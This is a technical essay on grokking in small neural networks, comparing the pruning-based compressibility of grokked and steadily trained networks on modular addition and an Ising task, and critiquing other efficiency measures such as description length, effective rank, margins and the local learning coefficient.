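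It would be best to compare networks the same number of steps after each one generalised, because the representation may keep changing. In Schiffman's addition networks, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions when training continued with weight decay, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26.

A successful transplant would not show that the two networks use the same algorithm, since different steps can produce interchangeable activity. One could test this by replacing φ₁ and φ₂ in each neuron with their average, which turns a torus into a disc. If a network relies on varied phases to handle all pairs equally well, its output for the correct answer at each frequency should shrink roughly in proportion to |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. Finding that pattern in both networks would be good evidence that they combine their waves in the same way.

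## Pruning as a test of encoding efficiency

Two networks that both use waves to add may need very different numbers of weights. Manning-Coe and colleagues compare such networks by pruning them, or setting some of their weights to zero, and then checking how well they still perform. By this measure, a network that still works after losing most of its weights encodes its features efficiently.

### From a pruning curve to a number

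Manning-Coe and colleagues prune each finished network as follows:

1. Within each layer, rank the weights by absolute value.
2. Set the smallest fraction p of the weights in every layer to zero and leave the rest as they are.
3. Measure the accuracy a(p) on the test data.
4. Repeat this for values of p from 0 to 1 and find the area under the resulting curve.

The area a and the compressibility c are

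a = ∫ a(p) dp
c = 1 / (1 − a)

If a network gets every test sum right until 80% of its weights are pruned, and none right after that, the area is 0.8 and c is 5, because the network needs a fifth of its weights. If accuracy holds until 95% of the weights are pruned, the area is 0.95 and c is 20. Real curves slope down gradually, so c averages over all levels of accuracy.

Under this formula, c rises faster as the area approaches 1. Increasing the area from 0.80 to 0.81 raises c from 5 to about 5.3, while increasing it from 0.95 to 0.96 raises c from 20 to 25. For very prunable networks, a small change in the curve can therefore look like a large gain in efficiency.

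The ranking also assumes that small weights matter least, which is only roughly true. If we multiply all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, the neuron has the same effect as before, but its incoming weights rank higher and its outgoing weights rank lower. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of damage, because a network with a large margin can lose much of its signal before its top answer changes.

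### The compressive regime

In modular addition, the weight multiplier w0 hardly affects how compressible grokked networks are, and their pruning curves lie on top of one another. Below w0 ≈ 0.4, where networks learn steadily, compressibility rises as w0 falls. Manning-Coe and colleagues call this range the compressive regime.

Networks that can be pruned more also have a higher final training loss, which rises roughly linearly with compressibility. The difference is small, since every network still reaches 100% accuracy. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relation between compressibility and test loss, or between compressibility and the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's complexity.

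Lowering w0 changes both the training loss and the network's compactness, so the two would move together even if neither affected the other. The straight line therefore doesn't mean that a higher training loss makes a network compact. Testing whether the loss itself matters would require changing it while keeping the multiplier fixed, for example by stopping training at different times.

Small starting weights may help because they let the weights in a few parts of the network grow much larger than the rest. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) studies models in which each quantity is a product of several trainable numbers, much as the signal through a hidden neuron depends on an incoming and an outgoing weight. Training from small starting values favours sparse solutions, in which most of the quantities are zero. With large starting values, training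 favours them only if explicit weight decay is added.

A toy calculation shows why the starting size matters. Two products each have the form y × y, where y grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The first product grows at twice the rate of the second, and training stops when the first reaches 1.

| Both start at | First y ends at | Second y ends at | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
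| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a small initialization, the second product ends up 1% as large as the first, and we could delete it with almost no effect. With a large initialization, it ends up half as large as the first, so deleting it would do substantial harm. This is only a guess at what happens in the addition networks, because they train with Adam, which evens out the step sizes that drive the effect in the toy model.

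On the Ising task, however, Manning-Coe and colleagues found no clear relation between compressibility and the weight multiplier, and no trade-off with the final loss. In their March 2025 slides, they also report no difference in compressibility between grokked and steadily trained networks on this task.

However, the test is much less sensitive here than it is for the addition network. The two convolutional layers have fewer than 100 parameters between them, while the layer after them has about 6,500. Deleting 90% of the weights in every layer leaves only a handful in the filters that detect mismatched neighbours. The pruning curve may therefore reflect how soon the filters break more than how efficiently the large layer encodes the energy. The addition network doesn't have this problem, since it has about 116,000 weights in one layer and 58,000 in the other.

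Compressibility also has a narrower range in the Ising task. A network that always gives the same answer is right about half the time on balanced data, so c can hardly fall below 2. No network can do better than about 95% on new snapshots, so c can't rise much above 20. c also depends partly on how accurate the network was before pruning. A network that drops to chance accuracy after losing 80% of its weights has a c of 7.1 if it started at 95% accuracy and 5.6 if it started at 90%. Such differences between seeds could hide a modest effect of the multiplier, though probably not a very large one.

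### The 25-fold figure

The most extreme result comes from addition networks trained with ten times the usual weight decay, 0.0003 instead of 0.00003. These networks need 32% of their weights to keep 95% accuracy at w0 = 2, but only 5% at w0 = 1. Manning-Coe and colleagues describe this as 25-fold compression relative to the original network.

Keeping 5% of the weights compresses the network by a factor of 20. The figure of 25 could be the value of c, which would require an area of 0.96. That is possible if accuracy falls gradually as the last 5% of the weights are removed, but the paper presents the two figures as equivalent without explaining the difference.

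The paper also describes the result as a fivefold improvement, but the baseline varies. The abstract compares the extreme network with grokked networks, while the body compares it with the highest compression at the settings used in the rest of the main text, which came from steady training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of grokking, because weight decay also differs. *Same features, different encodings* states no baseline for its factor of ten.

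A cleaner comparison is between the two networks with the higher weight decay, which differ only in their multiplier. One needs 6.4 times as many weights as the other to reach the same accuracy. But it isn't clear that one grokked and the other learned steadily. With the lower weight decay, grokking begins at w0 ≈ 0.4, and both of these multipliers are above that. Stronger decay usually shortens the delay, so the onset may well have risen to between 1 and 2. If it stayed at 0.4, the most compressible network in the study would also have grokked.

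The more compressible networks here have lower training and test losses, so the trade-off with training loss is also absent in this setting, and compression seems to have no drawback. But it is hard to achieve. Manning-Coe and colleagues found these training settings in a rough search, and networks with a 30% higher weight decay don't learn at all.

### Settings that create or remove the advantage

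The compressive regime disappears when Manning-Coe and colleagues train with batches of 200 examples instead of 64. Lowering the multiplier still changes whether a network groks, but it no longer makes the network significantly more compressible, so steady learning alone is not enough to make a network compact.

It is unclear why the batch size matters, because changing it changes several things at once. Over 1,000 epochs, batches of 200 give 45,000 training steps instead of 140,000, so weight decay has less than a third as many steps in which to shrink unneeded weights. Each step is also less noisy. Training with batches of 200 for about 3,100 epochs would equalise the number of steps. If the compressive regime returned, the original runs were too short for it to appear. If it didn't, the noise of small batches would be the likelier cause.

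*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that networks trained with higher learning rates keep more of their test accuracy when whole neurons or filters are removed. This may be relevant to the weight multiplier w0, because lowering it under Adam acts partly like raising the learning rate, at least early in training.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that networks can grok yet differ in how much they can be pruned. It trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. With Adam and weight decay, the networks grokked, and about 84 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up almost unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size.

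These neurons fade because Adam usually adds weight decay to the gradient and then rescales the total to a step of roughly fixed size. If a neuron receives little gradient, decay makes up most of the total, and most of the step goes into shrinking the neuron. Sager and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the gradients of all first-layer neurons to the same size. The networks still grokked and still added with waves, but no neuron went unused.

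Networks trained with ordinary gradients can be pruned much further than those trained with equalised gradients. When Sager and colleagues removed first-layer neurons in order of the size of their outgoing weights, the networks with ordinary gradients stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of the neurons were gone, compared with only 20% for those with equalised gradients. Both kinds generalised after a delay, so networks can differ in how far they can be pruned even when they have all grokked.

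Sager and colleagues also varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.5 to 4, which barely changed how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the neurons. This fits the flat curves that Manning-Coe and colleagues found among grokked networks. Sager and colleagues' result isn't evidence against the compressive regime, because they used all the training data at every step, and even batches of 200 remove that regime. They also didn't look for steady learners at small multipliers.

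Networks can also become more compact without a plateau. *MINAR* (2026) examines a network that learned Bellman-Ford, an algorithm for finding shortest paths in a graph. The network generalised almost immediately, and regularisation then refined it into a more concise circuit. Compression came after generalisation here, whereas explanations of grokking often treat it as the reason a network finally generalises.

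Manning-Coe and colleagues attribute compressibility to the weight multiplier, not to grokking. This describes their results better than the headline contrast between grokking and learning, but it is still too broad. The multiplier has little effect on pruning among grokked networks, with batches of 200 or in the Ising task. It seems to affect compressibility only in combination with other settings, which nobody has yet identified.

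Whether a prunable network is better depends on its use. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, the networks with many unused neurons lost more accuracy when neurons were removed at random. But they learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the networks that used all their neurons and 1,410 for networks starting from scratch. Removing the unused neurons beforehand eliminated about two thirds of that advantage, so those neurons were helping the networks learn subtraction.

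### Other ways of choosing what to delete

A network's apparent efficiency also depends on how we choose which weights to delete. Manning-Coe and colleagues tried ranking all the weights in the network together instead of layer by layer. They could then delete more weights without losing accuracy, but they regard the improvement as an artefact. Most of the smallest weights are in a large, fully connected layer, so pruning the whole network at once is much like pruning that layer alone. In the Ising network, global pruning could delete 90% of all the weights without removing any from the convolutional filters. The researchers also tried a compromise, dividing each weight by the norm of its layer before ranking them all together.

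Fisher pruning ranks weights by how sensitive the network's output is to them. Each weight θ_i gets the score

g_ii = average of (∂ ln f / ∂θ_i)²

where f is the network's output probability and the average is over a sample of the training data. Weights with the lowest scores go first. With this method, Manning-Coe and colleagues found no consistent advantage for grokked or steadily trained networks. In the Ising task, a grokked network with w0 = 10 looked more prunable than a steadily trained one with w0 = 0.1, but other multipliers that gave steady learning reversed the order. In modular addition, the settings that caused grokking didn't produce more prunable networks either.

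This result needs some caution because the paper mentions a batch size of 200 in describing the Fisher comparison. If the addition networks also trained with that batch size, there was no compressive regime to detect in them.

Fisher pruning also did worse than magnitude pruning, which puzzled Manning-Coe and colleagues. The Fisher scores are much more unequal than the weights themselves, so one might expect them to separate important weights from unimportant ones more sharply. Part of the explanation may be that the score ignores how far a weight has to move when we delete it. For a small change δ in a single weight, the output distribution changes by about

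½ g_ii δ²

Deleting a weight θ_i means changing it by δ = −θ_i, so the damage is roughly ½ g_ii θ_i². This is 0.005 for a weight of 0.01 with a score of 100, and 0.5 for a weight of 1 with a score of 1. Fisher pruning deletes the second weight first, although deleting it does a hundred times as much damage. The approximation becomes inaccurate for large changes, but ranking weights by g_ii θ_i² would probably be a fairer test than using either factor alone.

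Greedy pruning instead directly measures the effect of removing each remaining neuron, deletes the one whose removal increases the training loss least, and repeats. Sager and colleagues compared it with magnitude pruning in networks with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer. The table gives the average number of first-layer neurons left just before test accuracy falls below 95%. The last network in the table also has a trainable multiplier on each neuron's input, and weight decay applies to these multipliers too.

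| Network | Magnitude pruning | Greedy pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 143 | 73 |
| Equalised gradients | 1,692 | 171 |
| Extra multiplier with decay | 18 | 18 |

The network with equalised gradients needs almost twelve times as many neurons as the one with ordinary gradients under magnitude pruning, but only a little over twice as many under greedy pruning. Both networks start at 99.8% test accuracy, so the gap doesn't come from one being closer to the threshold. Magnitude pruning does badly on the equalised network because all its neurons have outgoing weights of nearly the same size, so weight size can't be used to identify the redundant ones.

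The same could be true of Manning-Coe and colleagues' grokked networks. Their low compressibility may mean that they need more weights, or that their redundant weights are too large for magnitude pruning to remove. Greedy pruning of whole neurons would help distinguish these possibilities, and it would take little compute because the hidden layer has only 512 neurons.

Retraining could narrow the gap further. Manning-Coe and colleagues prune in one go, which measures how efficiently a network already uses its weights rather than how small it could become. Iterative pruning alternates between deleting some weights and training the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that this method consistently finds the strongest sparse networks. A grokked network that fails after losing 70% of its weights at once might survive the same loss in stages.

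Some grokked networks tolerate very little simplification. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, then undid the smallest half of the changes that training had made to the weights. The remaining changes made up 99.3% of the total squared change, yet accuracy fell to chance. It began to recover only when Xu kept 80% of the changes. Ordinary pruning sets weights to zero, whereas this test returned them to their starting values. Xu had no steadily trained networks for comparison, so the fragility may come from the architecture or from learning two tasks at once rather than from grokking.

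Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, point out that every method of simplifying a network has its own definition of relevance. Magnitude pruning defines it by size, Fisher pruning by sensitivity, and greedy pruning by the effect on the training loss. Manning-Coe and colleagues' finding that steadily trained networks can be more efficient than grokked ones so far rests only on magnitude pruning.

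### Whether the most compact networks still use waves

The evidence for shared features is weakest in the most compressible addition networks. Manning-Coe and colleagues report that the mean IPR, which measures how periodic the weights are, falls as compressibility rises in the compressive regime. In the extreme networks it falls by nearly a factor of ten, and they describe the periodic structure as almost completely broken down. A tenfold drop from about 0.5 gives 0.05, not far above the 0.02 to 0.03 that *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* reports for random weights.

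Some conflict between waves and pruning is unavoidable, because a wave has hardly any weights near zero. If we keep only the largest fraction q of a pure wave's weights, its height at the original frequency shrinks to a fraction

q + sin(πq)/π

of what it was. This is also the share of the remaining power that is still at the original frequency, with the rest spread over other waves. Keeping half the weights preserves 82% of the wave, which is why even a perfectly periodic network can lose many weights. Keeping a fifth preserves 39%, and keeping a twentieth preserves only 10%. A network with 512 equally strong, perfectly periodic neurons would therefore lose most of its structure long before it was down to 5% of its weights.

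So an addition network that still works with 5% of its weights must be organised differently. Perhaps a few periodic neurons perform the whole computation and the rest are unused. The mean IPR counts every neuron equally, however small its weights, so unused neurons can lower it. For example, 5% of 512 neurons is about 26. If 26 neurons had an IPR of 0.5 and the other 486 had random weights with an IPR of 0.02, the mean would be 0.044, close to the reported drop. The features would then be intact but encoded in fewer neurons.

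The other possibility is that the neurons are no longer periodic. Each might have large weights for only a few of the 113 numbers and weights near zero for the rest. That would also make the network easy to prune and lower the IPR, since a neuron with a single nonzero weight has its Fourier content spread evenly over all frequencies. The network would then have become small by losing the features it was supposed to share with the grokked networks.

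The first explanation seems more likely. The pruned network still gets about 95% of unseen sums right, which neurons that each respond to a few particular numbers probably could not do. Manning-Coe and colleagues also use Adam, and standard software for Adam applies weight decay in the way that left neurons idle in Sager and colleagues' experiments. Idle neurons lowered the average in those experiments too. The mean share of the power in a neuron's input weights at its strongest frequency was 67% in networks with idle neurons and 88% in networks without them.

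Sager and colleagues also show that a very small network can keep the periodic method. In the network that needed only 18 of its 2,048 first-layer neurons, waves in a + b − c explained 75% of the variation in the outputs both before and after greedy pruning. In the network trained with ordinary gradients, pruning lowered the figure from 66% to 55%. These networks add modulo 31, which needs fewer outputs than addition modulo 113, and they have an extra layer, so the results don't show what happened in Manning-Coe and colleagues' extreme case.

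A direct test would be to recalculate the IPR after pruning, using only the neurons that still have substantial incoming and outgoing weights. If those neurons score near 0.5, the pruned network is still periodic. One could also delete neurons in order of their IPR. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) did this for networks trained on modular addition with some wrong answers in the training data. Deleting the least periodic neurons first made the networks forget the wrong answers, while deleting the most periodic ones first lowered their accuracy on new sums. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* similarly ranks neurons by importance and keeps the top group for generalising and the bottom group for memorising wrong answers. If the extreme networks kept their accuracy without their least periodic neurons, their low mean IPR would be a side effect of their many idle neurons.

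## Other measures of encoding efficiency

Pruning is one way to measure how efficiently a network stores what it has learned, but other measures can disagree with it. Suppose two networks that perform addition have 512 neurons each. The first uses only four of them. The second has ten copies of each of those four, with the weights into and out of every copy divided by √10, so it computes exactly the same outputs with forty neurons. Magnitude pruning can remove 508 neurons from the first network but only 472 from the second, so the first appears ten times as efficient. Most of the measures below give the two networks the same or nearly the same score.

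Several of these measures date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers were trying to explain why grokking happens. The researchers mostly compared memorising networks with generalising ones. A measure that easily separates those two may still be of little use for comparing two networks that both generalise.

### Weight norm for a given output

One early idea was that an efficient network produces large outputs from small weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a network groks when it can fit its training data either by memorising or by generalising. In their account, the network learns the memorising mechanism quickly and the generalising one slowly, but the generalising one needs a smaller weight norm for the same output. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards the generalising mechanism.

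To compare networks whose norms differ, we have to allow for how outputs grow with weights. In a network with κ layers of weights, ReLU neurons and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the outputs by s^κ. A reasonable score is therefore

efficiency = margin / ‖w‖^κ

Suppose two networks with κ = 2 both have a margin of 20, but one has a norm of 10 and the other a norm of 14.1. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.1. If we shrank the second network's weights until its norm was also 10, its margin would fall to 10.

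Varma and colleagues tested their idea on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels to get pure memorisation and others on large datasets to get pure generalisation. From the second group, they kept only networks in which waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the outputs. Memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given output as the number of training examples rose, while the norm that generalising networks needed stayed flat. Memorising should therefore need a smaller norm than generalising below some critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if they continued training it on few enough examples.

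Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised at once when they trained on 60% or more of the pairs, so many of the generalising networks here probably learned steadily, with no plateau. If others did grok, the flat line suggests that grokked and steadily trained networks need about the same norm. But Varma and colleagues did not sort their runs by delay, and the norm varied so much between seeds that it hid even the tendency of outputs to grow with weights. They suspect the norm varied because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

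The four-neuron and forty-neuron networks have the same sum of squared weights, so weight norm can't be used to distinguish them. It could also be misleading for Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks. Their weight decay on the addition task is so weak that some of the starting weights may survive training, which would make a network with a high multiplier look inefficient because of weights it doesn't use.

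### Linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, objected that a weight norm has no natural meaning as an amount of information. They proposed counting roughly how many different linear functions one would need to reproduce the network:

1. Take two inputs, i and j, and move from one to the other in a straight line, recording the outputs at 21 evenly spaced points.
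2. Fit a straight line to each output and average the r² values. The result, L_ij, is 1 if the outputs also move in straight lines.
3. Do this for every pair, put the values in a matrix, find its eigenvalues and divide their absolute values by their total to get shares q_i.
4. Calculate the linear mapping number, 2^S, where S = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

With two inputs, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and L₁₂ elsewhere, so the shares are (1 + L₁₂)/2 and (1 − L₁₂)/2. If L₁₂ = 1, a single linear function covers both inputs and the number is 1. If L₁₂ = 0, the number is 2, and if L₁₂ = 0.5, it is 1.75.

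On three small tasks, including addition modulo 31, the linear mapping number decreased between memorisation and generalisation, and its relationship with test loss was closer to linear than the weight norm's. In another of the tasks, the network compared two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. After it had generalised, its linear mapping number stopped falling at 15, rose to 20 and fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network moved between two correct solutions, one that treats the digit pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as the same case, leaving three cases per digit, and one that handles all four pairs separately. They did not check this by examining the network's internals, but it is a rare example of a complexity measure that may differ between two solutions that both generalise.

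The linear mapping number is hard to apply to modular addition with one hidden layer. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' network, each output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' activity plus a constant, so the linear mapping number from that activity to the outputs is always 1. One would have to start from the inputs instead, but a point halfway between two inputs doesn't represent any sum. A low value also doesn't prove that a network has learned, since an untrained network is close to linear and scores low too.

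### Description length

The ideal measure of the information in a network might be the length of the shortest computer program that prints its weights. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any compressed file sets an upper limit on it. A file made directly from the weights is a poor guide, because most of it records random leftovers from the start of training and from training itself. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore throw away whatever the network can do without:

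1. Replace each weight matrix with one of lower rank, wherever that takes fewer numbers.
2. Round those numbers to multiples of some step Δ.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and search for the rank threshold and Δ that give the smallest file.

A 128 × 512 matrix holds 65,536 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 32 bits each. If a rank-8 approximation is enough, the matrix can be stored as 8 × (128 + 512) = 5,120 numbers. If 16 rounding levels are also enough, each number takes 4 bits, so the total before bzip2 compression is 20,480 bits, about 1% of the original.

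DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on four operations modulo 113. With weight decay or stronger regularisation, the networks' description length rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, it stayed high and the networks never generalised. So the main comparison is again between networks that generalise and networks that memorise.

All the regularised networks grokked, but those trained with added weight noise and a penalty on high rank ended with smaller files than those trained with weight decay alone. Grokked networks can thus differ in description length for reasons unrelated to grokking, much as Sager and colleagues found with pruning. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without the low-rank step, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall were no longer visible in the addition and subtraction networks with ordinary weight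 decay. A crude compressor can hide a real difference, which is a reason to be cautious about the flat pruning results on the Ising task.

### Effective rank and the spectrum of features

Effective rank turns a weight matrix's singular values σ_i (how much it stretches its inputs in each direction) into a count:

p_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j
effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.76, since one direction dominates.

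Effective rank has one advantage for comparing grokked with steadily trained networks. Multiplying a whole matrix by w0 leaves every p_i unchanged, so the multiplier has no direct effect on the measure. But it can have an indirect effect. Suppose training adds 10 directions of size 10 to a matrix that still contains 100 random directions from its starting weights. The effective rank is 63 if those random directions have size 1 and 17 if they have size 0.1, even though the network has learned the same thing in both cases.

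The optimiser can also change effective rank. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* took three perceptrons that had already reached 100% test accuracy on addition modulo 97 and continued training them with different values of the small constant that AdamW normally uses to prevent division by zero. Their effective rank averaged 115 at the start and ended between 95 and 118. With the usual value, the rank fell because the strongest directions grew while 63 weaker ones kept their size, and no direction became dispensable.

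In modular addition, effective rank may also be a better measure of how many features a network has than of how efficiently it encodes them. A transformer's embedding needs two directions per frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* finds that about eight directions are enough for four or so frequencies. A first layer that reads a and b separately needs four directions per frequency. If Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks use all 56 frequencies, the first layer would need 224 of a possible 226 directions, so it would be close to full rank whether or not the network had grokked. Copying neurons doesn't change the effective rank, because the four-neuron and forty-neuron networks have exactly the same nonzero singular values.

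Singh and colleagues applied effective rank to features instead of weights. They took the activity just before the output layer for all training examples and computed its correlation matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of components varies together. The singular values of this matrix are the squares of those of the activity itself, so strong directions count for more. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 become 100, 1 and 1, and the effective rank drops from 1.76 to 1.12. The effective rank of features is therefore not on the same scale as that of weights.

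They also fitted a power law to the sizes of the eigenvalues. The exponent, α, is easy to misread, because they associate a low α with more compressible features. This makes sense if α describes how common eigenvalues of each size are, with frequency proportional to λ^(−α). The i-th largest eigenvalue is then roughly proportional to

i^(−1/(α − 1))

With α = 2, the eigenvalues fall off as 1/i, and the 10 largest of 128 make up 54% of their sum. With α = 1.5, they fall off as 1/i², and the 10 largest make up 95%.

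Singh and colleagues found that transformers which generalised sooner also developed compact features sooner, whether the speed was changed through layer normalisation or weight decay. Comparing faster and slower generalisation is closer to our question than comparing generalising networks with memorising ones, but the faster networks had a different architecture or stronger weight decay, either of which could make features more compact by itself. Faster generalisation also did not always make the final features more compact. When only the attention layer's input was normalised, the features approached their lowest rank slightly earlier than without normalisation, but that rank was no lower.

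### The margin problem

Many claims about compactness, including Manning-Coe and colleagues' main one, rest on deleting part of a network and checking its accuracy, which depends only on which output is largest. Suppose a deletion lowers the output for the right answer by 0.1 and raises the runner-up by 0.1. That change makes the network's answer wrong if the two outputs were 1.0 and 0.9, but not if they were 1.0 and 0.5. A network with wider margins between its outputs can therefore stay accurate after larger deletions and appear more compact.

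*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tests how much this matters by truncating weight matrices, keeping only the k strongest directions. One count is the smallest k that preserves 99% of the test accuracy. The other is the smallest k for which

‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

where f is the list of all the network's outputs on the test data and f_k the same list after truncation. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the average output for each question is first subtracted, because adding the same amount to every output doesn't change the probabilities. The table gives average counts for addition modulo 97, with at most 128 directions per matrix.

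| Network | Keeps 99% of accuracy | Keeps outputs within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, squared error, step 11,000 (before generalising) | 119 | 122 |
| The same, step 20,000 | 65 | 122 |
| The same, step 100,000 | 89 | 127 |
| Perceptrons, cross-entropy, end of training | 48–51 | 70–81 |
| Transformer, end of training | 8–13 | 8–13 |

Between steps 11,000 and 20,000, the perceptron trained with squared error became almost twice as compact when measured by accuracy, but its compactness didn't change when measured by its outputs. The median margin rose from 0.025 to 0.47 over the same period. The directions that are unnecessary by the accuracy measure still affect the network's predictions. Random noise confined to them cut accuracy to 71%, while the same noise in the "necessary" directions cut it only to 92%.

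The output-based count also has a weakness, because it depends on the tolerance. Squared error trains the network to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96, and that exact pattern uses every frequency equally. Leaving out a single frequency changes the outputs by √(2/97), or 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. Those perceptrons were therefore almost certain to have a count near the maximum. The transformer is stronger evidence that a network can be compact, because its two counts agree.

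Manning-Coe and colleagues calculate compressibility from test accuracy, so some of the difference between their networks could be a difference in margins. Their training losses don't rule this out, even though the more prunable networks in the compressive regime have higher losses, which suggests smaller margins. A network's resistance to pruning depends on its margin relative to the overall size of its outputs, and a network with a higher loss can still have a larger relative margin. For example, doubling all the weights and constants in the last layer doubles the margin and lowers the loss (provided the answers are right), but the pruning curve stays exactly the same because every output is twice as large before and after pruning.

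Switching from accuracy to loss would not fully solve the problem. If the right answer leads each of 112 wrong ones by a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−m)), which reaches 1 when m falls to about 4.2. A network that starts with a margin of 10 can lose 58% of it before the loss reaches 1, and one that starts with a margin of 20 can lose 79%. DeMoss and colleagues' loss tolerance, which was 1 in their main experiments, therefore has the same bias as accuracy, though a milder one. The simplest remedy is to repeat the pruning and record ‖f_pruned − f‖ / ‖f‖ alongside accuracy. If the steadily trained networks also keep their outputs intact with fewer weights, their advantage doesn't come from margins.

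### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures complexity by how precisely one has to set the weights. Take a trained network and consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, m is a whole number that matters much less, and c is a constant. For two weights u and v with a loss of u² + v², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is u² alone, v can take any value, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = ½. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. In general, each weight that needs setting in the ordinary way adds ½, and redundancy lowers the total.

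This connects to description length because a larger target takes fewer bits to specify. Picking out a region of volume V(ε) within the whole space of weights takes about

log₂(total volume / V(ε)) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε)

bits, so a tolerance 1,000 times stricter costs about 10λ more bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a careful version of this. If a sender first transmits a model and then n examples encoded with its help, there is a code whose extra length, compared with knowing the true distribution from the start, grows as λ ln n. By a looser argument they also derive the number of bits needed for each of a network's d weights:

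b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

The argument is looser because it compares only volumes. Rounding confines the weights to a small cell, which can extend outside a long, thin region even when the cell has less volume.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They rounded the weights of saved checkpoints more and more coarsely and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more levels, and the relation was close to linear over a wide range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank ones gave a similar but looser trend, which flattened out late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight also harmed checkpoints with a higher LLC more.

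There is no such relation between the LLC and pruning in Manning-Coe and colleagues' addition networks, even in the compressive regime, where prunability varies widely. This surprised the researchers, since a more redundant network should be easier to compress.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies vary different things. Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints from a single training run. In most of the Pythia models, both the LLC and the number of levels needed rise smoothly throughout training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives curves much like those against the LLC. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training might fit just as well. Manning-Coe and colleagues compare finished networks with different starting weights, so a shared trend over time cannot produce a correlation.

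The LLC describes what happens close to the trained weights. Rounding moves every weight only a little, but pruning moves some weights all the way to zero. Consider a model whose output is (w₁ + … + w₁₀)x, where the data require the ten weights to add up to 1. One solution has a single weight of 1 and nine zeros, and another has ten weights of 0.1. Both have an LLC of ½, because only the sum matters. Yet we can delete nine weights from the first without changing its output, while deleting one from the second lowers its output by 10%. Similarly, the four-neuron and forty-neuron networks should have close LLCs even though one is far easier to prune. So a lack of correlation between LLC and magnitude pruning isn't very surprising. Urdshals and colleagues tried pruning by deleting attention heads at random and retraining, but the resulting curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

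The estimates themselves are another possible cause. Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly, so researchers let the weights wander randomly around their trained values w* and measure how much the loss L rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average L(w) − L(w*))

The setting nβ controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering, and a second setting, γ, pulls the weights back towards w*. If the loss rises as ½hx² when the weights move a distance x in some direction, that direction contributes

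½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to the correct ½ if the curvature h is far above γ/nβ, and close to zero if it is far below. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, a ratio of 10. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used γ = 5 and nβ = 2 for a small network that groks addition modulo 53, a ratio of 2.5. A direction with a curvature of 1 would contribute 0.05 with the first pair of settings and 0.14 with the second. Manning-Coe and colleagues used published code but don't give their settings.

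Their networks may be especially sensitive to this choice. When a network gives every right answer a probability close to 1, its loss is nearly flat. The curvature with respect to an answer's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer, and it falls from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Two networks with the same encoding could therefore get different estimates because one is more confident, which is a version of the margin problem. Language models remain uncertain about most words, so the problem affects them less.

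The Pythia estimates have problems too. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues themselves consider such values unrealistic. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula above gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, so it cannot explain how many levels the models need and at most supports the direction of the trend.

The difference between rounding and pruning seems the strongest of these explanations, since it would make the two results differ even if the estimates were perfect. An easy test would be to round the weights of Manning-Coe and colleagues' trained networks and compare the number of levels each network needs with its LLC, at several values of γ and nβ. If a relation with the LLC appeared for rounding but not for pruning, both studies would be right about what they measured.

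### Measures used on grokked and steadily trained pairs

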